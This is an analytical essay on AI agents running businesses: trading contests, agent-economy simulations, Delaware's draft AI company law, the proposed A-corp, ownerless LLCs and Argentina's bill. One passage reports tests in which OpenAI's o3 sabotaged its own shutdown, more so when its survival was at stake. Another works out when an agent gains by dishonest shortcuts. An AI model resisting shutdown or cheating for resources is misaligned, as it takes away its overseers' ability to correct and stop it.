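In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, for which it provided six AI models with $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of a coin). Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and the six together lost more than a quarter of the money. The money was Nof1's, so the company kept the gains and bore the losses.

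Even the winner's profit is weak evidence of skill. The contest lasted only a few weeks, the traders could borrow to enlarge their bets, and with six contestants, one was likely to do well by chance. Trading in derivatives mostly moves money between traders, since one side of a contract gains what the other loses. A skilled trader can make a living this way, and trading can help prices reflect new information, but winning such bets doesn't show that an agent could run a shop.

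Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, became rich without trading or selling anything. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000 in bitcoin after exchanging messages with the chatbot online. That October, somebody else created a memecoin called GOAT, based on a joke religion in the chatbot's posts. Truth Terminal promoted the coin and people sent some to its wallet. The price then rose sharply, and the holdings were eventually worth more than $1 million.

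Truth Terminal's bitcoin was a gift. The rest of the wallet's value was an unrealised gain on tokens that were also gifts. Their market value overstated the cash the wallet could have raised, because selling a large share of a memecoin tends to push its price down. Truth Terminal's posts did help to create demand, much as a celebrity's endorsement does, but income from speculators lasts only as long as new buyers keep arriving. Ayrey, or whatever organisation he used to hold the assets, legally owned them.

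### Agents that trade with one another

The agents in these cases all either had instructions to run a business or worked in a setting that steered them towards making money. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested whether agents would start to trade and make deals without such instructions.

Researchers built 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents that ran on a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy". It lost 3 units for each day it stayed in the world and 0.08 units each time it used its model, and it dropped out when it had none left. Every day, the agents could work on three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them. They could also send messages, give each other energy and elect a leader, but they had no instructions to trade, cooperate or compete.

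In a separate world with no puzzles, the agents talked and held elections but never gave each other energy. Transfers began once they could work for energy. In the main experiment, agents made 86 transfers, some of them loans, across 10 of the 12 worlds. In 34 cases the recipient could not have covered the next day's charge without the transfer, and 30 of those recipients survived the charge.

Zhang and Shang also varied the leader's power. In half of the 12 worlds, the elected leader decided who worked on which puzzle, while in the others the software assigned puzzles at random. Leaders who could assign puzzles gave themselves more of the work, and some agents traded their votes for access to it. Inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher in the worlds where leaders had this power, on a scale from 0 to 1. But those worlds also had fewer days with no work assigned, and the longest time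 any agent went without work was shorter.

In another variation, energy was only a score, and running out had no effect. Energy transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched pairs of worlds, but the agents still competed in elections over who would assign the puzzles. They apparently gave energy away to keep others going, and competed for work even when they didn't need it to survive.

These agents did not support themselves either. In the main experiment they earned 944 units from puzzles, while their daily charges and model use came to roughly 3,800. They ran mainly on the energy they started with, and the average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days.

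Researchers can isolate causes in an experiment like this by changing one rule and keeping the rest the same. But the experiment can't show that AI systems would invent an economy from nothing, because the models had learned from human writing, which is full of loans, elections and bribes, and the software let them transfer energy and vote. It also provides little evidence about earning money from people. The software created new energy whenever an agent solved a puzzle, whereas a real customer has to give up money and can spend it elsewhere.

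### Whether agents now cover their costs

| Case | Starting money and its source | Human help | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | A small balance from the organisers | Restocking and supply | Not published | Loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | The organisers' money | Deliveries, purchases and rescue from bad deals | $2,649 partway through one quarter | Few loss-making weeks by the end; no figure for computing or staff time |
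| *Wall Street Journal* trial | $1,000 from the organisers | The customers were trying to trick it | Not published | Financial ruin |
| Vending-Bench 2, best model | $500, simulated | None | Simulated | $15,515 after a simulated year |
| Andon Market | $100,000 from Andon Labs | Two full-time employees at the outset | About $2,000 in the opening weeks | $60,000 left after five months |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | $350 from Bottleneck Labs | A working app to start from | $0 | $447 loss, apparently including computing |
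| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $2,100 from Bottleneck Labs | Accounts and equipment | $0 | Loss of nearly $3,200, including computing |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $15,000 from Andon Labs | None allowed | $826 | $2,742 loss before computing |
| Alpha Arena | $60,000 from Nof1 | Set-up only | None from customers | Loss of more than a quarter |
| Truth Terminal | $50,000 gift | Its creator ran the project | None from ordinary sales | More than $1 million on paper, from gifts and price gains |
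| AI Agent Economics, main experiment | 38 units of energy per agent, simulated | None | 944 units | Earned about a quarter of running costs |

Project Vend's second phase came closest to being a real business that covered its costs, but it had free help and its customers worked for the organiser. Andon Market apparently could not cover its computing bill, let alone wages and rent. In Bottleneck Labs' second test, computing cost almost eight times as much as everything the agents bought. On this evidence, AI agents do not yet cover their full costs when they run a business for real customers.

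However, this evidence is biased toward failure. Companies that test agents publish their failures because failures are interesting, while people whose agents make steady money have good reason to keep their methods secret. The tests also tend to exclude the arrangement most likely to work, in which a person who knows the trade makes the important decisions and agents do the rest. Such a business could be very profitable, but its profits would not show that an agent can run a business alone.

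Results have improved fastest in the simulation, where the record has risen steadily and the best model now ends the year with 31 times its starting money. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within nine months, but Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the newer model. Progress is harder to measure among businesses that must find their own customers. Seven models sold nothing in the test that Bottleneck Labs published in September 2026. Three newer models made 12 sales in the test that ended in December, but the rules were different. Those three spent $4.32 for every dollar they took in, excluding computing costs.

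## Companies run by an AI agent and owned by a person

Luna makes most of the decisions at Andon Market, but no court would recognise it as the manager of a company. Delaware, the leading US state for company registration, requires a corporation's directors to be human, according to Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* (2026). A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible, but Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, thought an agent probably could not start one because of the "human touches" involved, Government Technology reports.

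Two proposals would make an AI agent the official manager and leave the profits with a person or an ordinary company. They are Delaware's draft bill for an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and the "Algorithmic Corporation" (A-corp) from Arbel and colleagues.

### The state of the Delaware bill

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In July 2025 the governor signed *HJR 7* (Delaware General Assembly, 2025), which directed the state's AI Commission to work with the secretary of state on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test something new under supervision, with some of the usual rules suspended. By December, Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a group to work out a possible structure (Delaware Artificial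 Intelligence Commission, 2025).

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Nobody had introduced it by 19 November, when Quinn's article still linked to the June text. Spotlight Delaware expects the bill to be introduced in 2027, and the text may change before then. Because the bill creates a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

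### One owner and an AI manager

An AIC has exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member. The member can be a person or a Delaware company. But only organisations can apply to the sandbox, so a human founder would first have to set up an ordinary company.

An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, which prevents a simple chain in which one AI-run company owns the next. But the draft does not stop an AIC from buying an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC. The committee that runs the sandbox would have to notice the connection when the LLC applied.

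The member appoints an AI agent as manager. The draft makes this manager an agent of the company in the legal sense, so it can commit the AIC to a contract. The Hangzhou court refused to give a chatbot this status. The AIC can sue and be sued in its own name, but only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. If a customer refuses to pay a bill, the manager can send reminders, but the member has to decide whether to go to court.

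Under the bill, the agent has no share of an AIC's profits. Either the agent or the member may decide to pay them out, but only to the member. The agent can keep the money in the business if the member does not object, and can spend company funds on more computing if that serves the company's stated purpose. The agent does not own the company, and the member can replace the agent at any time, although *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as giving an AI agent its own legal entity.

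If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business itself and find a new agent within 30 days. The member also owes the AIC the duties of loyalty and care that human managers normally owe a company. The draft does not explicitly impose these duties on the AI manager, but the manager must follow the operating agreement and the statute, and keep a signed record of everything it does.

### How much money the company must hold

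The draft requires the member to put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized" and to add more whenever it falls short. To pass, the AIC must:

1. be able to continue as a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business;
2. have enough capital for the kind of business it does;
3. be able to pay its debts as they fall due;
4. have assets worth more than its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum amount; and
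5. hold at least that minimum amount in cash or in securities that it can quickly turn into cash.

The secretary of state sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose the minimum is $100,000. An AIC has $400,000 of assets, including $90,000 in cash, and owes $250,000. It meets the fourth condition because its assets exceed the $350,000 total of its debts and the minimum, but it fails the fifth because its cash is $10,000 below the minimum. The member must pay the $10,000 into the company, and if it does not, a creditor can enforce the obligation on the company's behalf.

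Now suppose the member has added the $10,000 and a customer then wins $1 million in damages. The AIC owes $1.25 million and needs assets of more than $1.35 million, but it has only $410,000. Read literally, the duty to add capital would require the member to put in another $940,000. Yet under the draft's limited liability rule, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The draft does not explain which rule takes priority. If the duty to add capital does, the member has far less protection than an ordinary shareholder. If limited liability does, the customer must share the $410,000 with the other creditors, which is the usual problem with undercapitalised firms.

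The capital test also affects whether someone can sue the member directly over what the AIC has done. A claimant might argue that the AIC was merely the member's tool, or was acting as the member's agent. The draft blocks both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The member is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. If the AI agent devises a fraud on its own, the member might not be liable under either exception.

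Delaware would treat an AIC as a partnership for state tax purposes, even though a partnership normally has at least two partners. A partnership's owners report its profits as their own income, so the agent's earnings would count as the member's income. The AIC itself would owe the state a flat $1,000 a year, and if the company became insolvent, the state would collect this debt before other creditors were paid.

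### Proving what an agent knew

Fraud cases often depend on what the seller knew and intended, which is hard to prove when the seller is software. The draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent has stored or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen.

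For example, if an agent sold a used van to a courier firm while a report of flood damage sat in its files, the AIC would struggle to argue that nobody had read the report. This seems fair, but the rule could reach much further, because an AI model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training. A court might have to decide whether an AIC "knew" of every product fault that anyone had described online.

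The presumption applies to the agent and the company but not to the member. It would help the courier firm win its case against the AIC but would not by itself give the firm a claim on the owner's money.

### How an AIC ends

An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this rule. A human member loses that status by dying, going bankrupt or becoming unable to do the job, and a corporate member by dissolving or going bankrupt. A representative of the last member may then wind up the business, paying its debts first. The rule is meant to prevent a program from trading after its owner has died. A member who disappears, however, remains the member until a court acts.

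Dissolving a company does not stop its software, so applicants must swear that they can shut the agent down. The secretary of state can also suspend a test and order the AIC to close.

Every test must end within 24 months, and the law expires after 36 months unless legislators extend it. An AIC may not do banking, and it may trade only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an organisation, not an individual. Quinn introduces the proposal by describing Andon Market, but an AIC could not run that shop under this definition because its customers are members of the public.

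Before doing business, the AIC would have to tell the other party who its member is, when the test will end and that the member has legal protection. The public could find the member's name on file, but could not use freedom-of-information requests to get the application, the description of the risks or any reports to the regulator. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Nobody could appeal against its decisions to admit or reject an applicant.

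### The case for the AIC and the objections

According to Spotlight Delaware, supporters argue that a small, temporary programme would show how autonomous businesses behave before the state writes permanent rules. This is reasonable because most published tests of AI-run businesses come from companies that set their own rules and chose what to disclose. The state could require capital, inspect records and stop a test. But outsiders would see little of the evidence while the tests were running, and a trial limited to business customers would reveal little about how AI-run companies treat consumers.

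State senator Stephanie Hansen welcomed the 2025 resolution because it would put Delaware "ahead of other states" in using the technology, according to Delaware News.

Legal scholars have asked who would be liable when an agent behaves badly, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. Under the draft, the AIC would be liable, up to the value of its assets. To recover more, a victim would have to rely on the exceptions to the member's protection or on the unclear duty to add capital. In October 2026, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

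Another objection concerns who designed the programme and who would run it. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai, a legal AI company, working with the secretary of state's office. In July 2026 *Fortune* published an article arguing for the AIC, which Patibanda-Sanchez wrote with Norm Ai's chief executive, John Nay. Its headline was first *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, but by the next morning it was *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, which doesn't name the firm.

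The secretary of state would have considerable power over the programme. She would chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members, set the minimum capital and recommend which applicants to admit. The draft does not stop a firm that helped to design the programme from applying to join it or selling services to applicants. The article's byline disclosed both authors' jobs, and private lawyers have long helped to write Delaware's company law, so the collaboration is not evidence of wrongdoing. But the official who would judge whether the experiment was working has already argued for it in public, alongside a company that might profit from it. The committee's records would be confidential and its decisions could not be appealed, which would do little to ease concern about this conflict of interest.

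### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues begin with a different problem, how to identify which AI system did something. They imagine someone in 2030 asking an agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself, consults models from other companies and uses an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the system has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and no one can tell which one decided to use the network or who it was working for.

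An A-corp would be a single legal person through which the whole group acts, and it would have to disclose its human owners. The owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could still hold them responsible for fraud, harmful instructions or leaving the company with too little money.

A digital certificate would show when an A-corp had acted. The owner would give a managing agent a private key, which it would use to issue limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Before accepting an order, a seller would check the permission against a public registry, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. If the permission was valid, the order would bind the A-corp, whichever agent had placed it. Investigators could later trace the order to the company and its owner.

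This is a practical answer for purchases and contracts, where the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate. It is less useful when an agent breaks into a network or damages a stranger's property, because nobody checks its certificate first. To address this, Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to act through A-corps whenever they deal with the public, and would penalise businesses that failed to check. An agent used for crime could still ignore the requirement. A thief with a copy of the key could also bind the company, because only the certificate would matter legally.

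### Whether an agent would care about losing the company's money

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must influence AI agents directly as well as identify their owners, because owners cannot watch everything their agents do, just as a supermarket chain cannot watch every employee. They think company property can make this direct influence possible.

Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If those resources belong to the A-corp, the agent that holds its main key has a reason to protect them. It will share full control only with agents that have the same goals, and will give others narrow permissions. For example, an agent that wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul might let an agent that prefers Copenhagen look up airport taxis, but would not give it the budget. If a manager trusts the wrong agents, its company will run out of money and close. Over time,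 the surviving A-corps should each behave like one actor with stable goals, and should avoid breaking the law because paying damages would use up resources they need.

The argument requires an agent, whether or not it is conscious or fears punishment, to expect that it will need the company's assets later and that it will be allowed to use them. The second expectation is doubtful because the profits belong to a human. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that an owner might instead pay a successful agent a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the company's money on its own goals.

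An owner's withdrawals can make dishonesty more attractive to an agent because they leave the company with less to lose. Suppose an agent wants the company to have as much money as possible. A dishonest shortcut would bring in $20,000, but there is a 30% chance that a court will take everything. If the company has $100,000, honesty leaves it with $100,000, while the shortcut leaves it with an average of $84,000 (70% of $120,000), so the agent should stay honest. If the owner has already withdrawn $80,000, honesty leaves the company with $20,000, while the shortcut leaves it with a higher average of $28,000 (70% of $40,000).

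In general, if the shortcut brings in g dollars and the chance of losing everything is p, honesty pays only when the company's assets are greater than

g × (1 − p) / p.

Here that is about $46,700. Delaware's draft would help because it forbids any payment to the member that would leave the AIC without adequate capital, but its fixed end date would hurt. An agent has little reason to protect its balance if it knows the company will close next month and the remaining money will go to the member, or if its only goal is to book one flight.

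The evidence that agents behave this way is mixed. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch how AI models respond, but their paper reports no results from it. In Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds, agents almost stopped giving each other energy once running out had no effect, so they did respond to consequences, but they faced no courts or damages. In Anthropic's office shop, Claudius was told to make a profit but still gave away discounts and sold goods at a loss. An agent that neglects the company's money in ordinary trading may not respond much to the risk of a lawsuit. Newer models manage money better, so the argument should become stronger as models improve.

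Arbel and colleagues also cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that some models act differently when their survival is at stake. It also shows a problem with the proposal, because an agent that obeys the law so that its company survives has the same reason to resist an owner or a court that wants to close it.

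The argument that badly run A-corps will fail has another weakness. Competition removes companies that waste money, including those that lose it in court, but not companies that cause harm undetected, which may grow faster than honest competitors. A group of agents with a single stable goal would also be better at hiding the harm it had caused.

Human owners can respond to the threat of damages even if their agents do not. An owner who could lose $100,000 has a reason to limit the agent's spending, tell it to avoid legal risks and replace it if it ignores instructions. The certificates would make the threat more credible by showing whose company had acted.

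## Companies with no human owner

Under both Delaware's AIC and the A-corp, a human or an ordinary company collects the profits and can replace the agent if it does badly. Delaware's draft would close an AIC that lost its only member. But some legal scholars think a company could exist without such an owner. Unlike an agent that only has a wallet, the company would have legal title to its assets, and no human would have a residual claim on its earnings.

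This is unlikely to happen by accident, because heirs or the state normally inherit a dead owner's shares. Someone would have to plan it.

### Bayern's zero-member company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explained in 2014 how to do this with an American LLC. The owners of an LLC are its members, and its operating agreement is the contract that governs how it works. The method has four steps:

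1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that binds the company to follow the decisions of a particular program.
3. The person transfers the program, and any money it needs, to the company.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Suppose the program rents out computer servers. Before the fourth step, its founder could rewrite the agreement, replace the program or take the profits. Afterwards nobody has the authority to do any of these things, but the company can still own servers, sign contracts and sue customers who don't pay. The program still owns nothing, but it controls what the company does with its property. No legislature chose to give software this power, but Bayern argues that it follows from the freedom LLC laws give people to write their own operating agreements.

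A founder who leaves the company may still receive some of its money. Many US states have adopted versions of a model law, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under it, a departing member loses the right to vote but keeps the right to any payments the company makes on their share. The company has no human claimant only if the founder gives up that right too.

### Would the law dissolve it?

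The model law dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Delaware's ordinary LLC law also dissolves a company without members unless a new member joins, normally within 90 days.

Bayern answers that the founder could cancel the 90-day rule in the operating agreement, because the model law lists the rules an agreement cannot change and this one is not on the list. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has criticised the idea, doubts that courts would accept this, because legislators wrote these laws for businesses that people own. Bayern's reading fits the words of the model law, but a judge could reasonably decide that a company needs at least one member to be a company. No court appears to have ruled on the question, which a legislature could settle with a one-sentence amendment.

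Two companies that own each other would be harder to rule out. The founder forms companies A and B, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, as the law requires, but no human owns either one. To prevent this, the law would have to require a human at the end of every chain of ownership.

### Competition to register companies

In a 2018 article, the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that governments would struggle to stop the spread of "algorithmic entities", his term for companies and other legal entities that no human controls. He expected them to do best in crime, where having nobody for the police to arrest is a great advantage.

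His argument starts from the fact that a company can register in one place and trade in another. The place where it registers collects the registration fees, and the law there usually governs who may own and manage the company. If nine jurisdictions ban algorithmic entities and a tenth allows them, the entities can register in the tenth or move there. The other nine lose the fees but still have the entities trading in their territory, so each has a reason to drop its ban. Bans are also hard to enforce because officials often don't know who controls a company. The United States had planned to make most small companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country.

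Banks generally have to identify the people behind a corporate customer, so a jurisdiction gains little by registering ownerless companies that no bank will accept. An agent that works entirely in stablecoins can avoid this problem until it needs to pay someone who wants ordinary money.

Wyoming and the Marshall Islands have made human managers optional for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), though neither set out to create ownerless companies. A DAO is a body whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, usually with people voting with digital tokens. Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as an LLC and lets software manage it. The law is still written for DAOs that have members. It also dissolves a DAO that takes no action for a year, but a program would avoid this by continuing to trade. Wyoming's 2024 law for nonprofit DAOs requires at least 100 members. The Marshall Islands,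 which passed a DAO law in 2022, requires the largest holders of voting rights to identify themselves.

### What Argentina's president proposed

In an early June 2026 *Financial Times* article titled "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself", Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a new category of "non-human corporations" operated by AI agents or robots. Futurism quotes him as writing that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". He compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and wrote, according to RealClearWorld's *Milei’s AI Gamble* (2026), "Let Buenos Aires be for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail." According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, contributed to the article.

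Milei also promised unregulated AI and low corporate taxes. A head of state openly inviting AI businesses to register in his country is an example of the kind of competition LoPucki predicted.

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May that would replace the 1972 general companies law, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval. Congress had not passed it by 3 July, when The Next Web published *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

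### What the bill provides

The government's text of the bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), dated the day before the bill went to Congress, defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business and to share its profits and losses. A company would therefore need at least one shareholder, although The Next Web reports that the bill would allow a company with none. The shareholders can themselves be companies, so Milei was right that they need not be human. But the same is true of ordinary companies in most countries, and there are usually people further up the chain of ownership.

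Two forms of company in the bill resemble what Milei described. Any type of company could declare itself "Automated" if AI agents or other autonomous software carried out its business and it needed no human workers for its ordinary operations. The bill would also make the DAO a separate type of company.

| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | The bylaws must identify every member | The founding document need not name any members, but the software must link every share to an identified holder |
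| Representation | Human directors, or a company that acts through a named human | At least one human legal representative |
| Capital | The members choose the amount | Shares need not have a face value |
| Liability for harm | The company pays from its own assets; directors are liable if they were at fault | The DAO pays from its own assets; the representative is liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the bylaws or instructions |

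An AI agent could not be a director of either form, because directors must be human or legal persons. Human directors could let an AI system make decisions, but they would remain responsible for setting it up and supervising it. But if a director had supervised the system properly and it still caused harm, the victim could normally claim only against the company.

The company might have very little money. At formation, members would normally pay in 25% of the cash they had promised, but the bylaws could set a different percentage. The draft's rules on capital have no equivalent of Delaware's requirement that an owner keep adding money when the company runs short. A court could hold members or controllers liable if they used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights, but under the draft, judges should use this power sparingly.

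The Next Web also reports that a DAO needs a human who is liable for its debts. This person, the promoter, has unlimited liability only for the costs of forming and registering the DAO. Once registered, the DAO takes over the debts the promoter properly ran up for that purpose.

*Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill on the website of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, is stricter. Every automated company would need a person living in Argentina who is responsible for the system's lawful operation. If the position stayed vacant for more than 30 days, directors and members who tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for new debts. Larger or riskier companies would need insurance. If a DAO operated anonymously, anyone who had controlled it in practice or benefited from it would have unlimited liability.

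### Could an Argentine company lose its last owner?

An unusual provision in the government's draft might make Bayern's method possible. It would let a company's bylaws allow members to leave without giving a reason, provided they had no outstanding obligations and gave up the value of their shares. A founder might set up an Automated company with themselves as the only member and then use this right to leave.

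Under Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft, having no members is not on the main list of reasons for dissolving a company, and courts are to favour a company's survival in cases of doubt. But the right to leave appears among rules that seem written for companies where other members remain, and the definition of a company requires at least one person. With no members, nobody could appoint directors or approve the accounts. A court could dissolve the company if this paralysis lasted a year and disrupted its operations. If the software kept serving customers, the company's human director could argue that its operations had not been disrupted.

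The DAO rules leave a similar gap. They do not require the promoter to be a member, and the DAO-specific grounds for dissolution do not include having no members. A court would have to decide whether the general definition of a company still applied.

An ownerless company could also come from abroad. The draft recognises a foreign company that exists under its home country's law, and allows it to own an Argentine company once it has registered and appointed a representative. If even one American state accepted Bayern's zero-member LLC, that LLC could own an Automated company in Buenos Aires. The Argentine company would have a properly identified member, but no human would own either company. This is why LoPucki thought one permissive jurisdiction could undermine the rules of others.

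### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times*. His main objection was that human executives can go to prison and AI systems cannot, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. An AI system might therefore take risks or exploit legal loopholes that would deter a human, and a country could end up with powerful organisations whose decisions no person is responsible for. Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, apparently a translation of Harari's article, says such companies could own property, hire workers and sue people.

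Harari also used Milei's own historical comparison, the Dutch East India Company, to argue against him. The company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia there and ruled the region from it, and Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) adds that the company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand to trade with nobody else. These crimes show how dangerous a powerful company can be, but they are weak evidence for requiring human owners, because the Dutch company had human shareholders and directors.

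Milei answered that prison is not the only deterrent. Companies cannot go to prison either, but courts can fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. He argued that these penalties could also deter an AI agent if it values its survival or resources.

The comparison with ordinary companies is limited because their penalties fall on people. A fine costs shareholders money, and a manager who breaks the law may lose a job or go to prison. Where an AI agent runs a company that nobody owns, a fine deters only if the agent cares about the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues also assume that the agent cares about these assets in the case of the A-corp.

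A company with no owner could keep all its profits, so its AI agent would have more to lose by acting dishonestly. Owners who take large dividends can leave a company with so little money that its agent gains by risking a dishonest shortcut. But an ownerless company would also have no owner with money at stake to restrain the agent, which might spend or move the assets before a court could seize them.

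Milei also cited Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* to suggest that advanced AI might be cautious and predictable. The book is a poor example, since in many of its stories the robots' built-in rules produce behaviour their makers did not expect.

Milei's better argument is that autonomous businesses may appear whether or not the law recognises them. A registered company has a name, an address and assets that a court can seize, while an ownerless program with a wallet may have none of these. Enforceable contracts would give honest businesses a reason to register. An agent set up for fraud would have much less reason to register, and his proposal would do little about such agents.

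Both men were debating a more independent company than the one in the government's draft. The draft requires a human director or representative, who could be prosecuted for a crime they had committed. Harari's concern applies most strongly when that person has followed the rules but does not understand what the system is doing.

### Who gets the profits

In an ordinary company, profits belong to the company until it pays them to shareholders as dividends. If there are no shareholders, the founding documents can specify another use for the money. The Argentine draft allows a company's bylaws to specify any use, and a Bayern-style operating agreement could do the same. The founder might choose a charity, a relative or the development of better software. If the documents don't specify a use, the money stays in the company.

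Some of the money would still reach people as payment for work or supplies. The director of an ownerless Argentine company, the one human it would be legally required to have, might do especially well. The draft assumes that directors are paid and lets members dismiss them, but in a company with no members, nobody inside could easily object if the director's pay kept rising.

The company could spend the rest on any lawful activity its founding documents allowed. It might buy more computing power or land, hire staff, take over other companies, or make political donations where the law permits them. Human owners usually want spending to make them richer or to support something they value, but an ownerless company would have only its program's instructions to follow. If those instructions were to publish as many web pages as possible, it might spend all its money doing so even if nobody read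 them.

### What would stop it from keeping the money

Shareholders who think a company is hoarding cash can replace its directors or sell to a buyer who will pay the money out. An ownerless company would face neither threat, and nobody would have the right to ask it for a dividend. If it made $50,000 a year after all its costs and paid nothing out, it would have $1 million after 20 years, even without interest, though it could still lose the money through bad decisions, theft or lawsuits.

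Charitable foundations also have no human owner, and some control large businesses. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. But foundations have human boards and a purpose that a regulator or court can enforce. US tax law also pushes private foundations to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, a rule that doesn't apply to LLCs.

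Lawmakers have limited this kind of saving before. When the London banker Peter Thellusson died in 1797, his will left most of his fortune to grow untouched until the last of his living sons, grandsons and great-grandsons had died. Parliament feared that such fortunes could become enormous, and in 1800 it restricted how long a trust could save its income. Thellusson's own trust continued, but legal costs consumed much of the growth, and his heirs received far less than predicted. England removed the restriction for most new private trusts in 2009.

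The Argentine draft has no comparable limit. Reserves that members vote to create must be reasonable in size, but the draft sets no clear limit on reserves created by the bylaws. The bylaws can also renew the company's term automatically. Officials could close an inactive company, pay its debts and give what was left to public education, subject to any claims from members. But the company must have filed no accounts for ten years in a row, among other conditions, so an ownerless company could avoid this by filing once a decade.

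## Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm

An ownerless company that never pays dividends might build up enough money to compensate anyone it harms. Other AI-run ones would have very little. Someone who wins $1 million in damages from a company with $50,000 can collect at most $50,000. Limited liability normally protects the owners, so the victim bears the rest of the loss.

### Why a company with little money takes too little care

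A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages that a court could order. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such parties take up risky activities too often and take too little care over them. Someone with $30,000, for example, has the same reason to avoid an accident that does $100,000 of damage as one that does $30,000, because either would cost them everything they have.

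The same reasoning applies to deliberate violations. Suppose a company can save $2 million by dumping chemical waste in a river, which would do $10 million of harm to people downstream, and courts punish half of such violations. A company that could pay for all the harm would expect to lose $5 million by dumping, so it has good reason not to. A company with only $1 million would expect to lose $0.5 million, so it would gain $1.5 million on average.

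If a violation brings in g dollars and the chance of punishment is p, the threat of losing its assets deters a company only if it has more than

g / p.

In the waste example, the company needs $4 million in assets to have enough reason to take care. Shavell (2005) notes in a footnote to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that a party has more reason to take care if a court can also take what it gained. That would halve the amount needed to $2 million, but if the company has already spent its $2 million gain or sent it elsewhere, it again needs $4 million. Even a company with $4 million could not fully compensate the people downstream.

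The example combines two problems, failing to catch the wrongdoer and catching one who cannot pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them. Even if courts caught every violation, the company with $1 million would still dump its waste. A company with $50 million would also dump its waste if courts caught only one violation in ten, because its expected loss would be $1 million. Courts could deter the richer company by raising damages above $20 million, but that wouldn't deter the poorer one, which can't pay the existing damages.

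A company that the state can dissolve stands to lose its future profits as well as its bank balance. If the company with $1 million also expected future profits worth $3 million today, it would have $4 million at stake and would just break even by dumping. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that governments can already switch off an AI-run company, because states may dissolve the companies they create.

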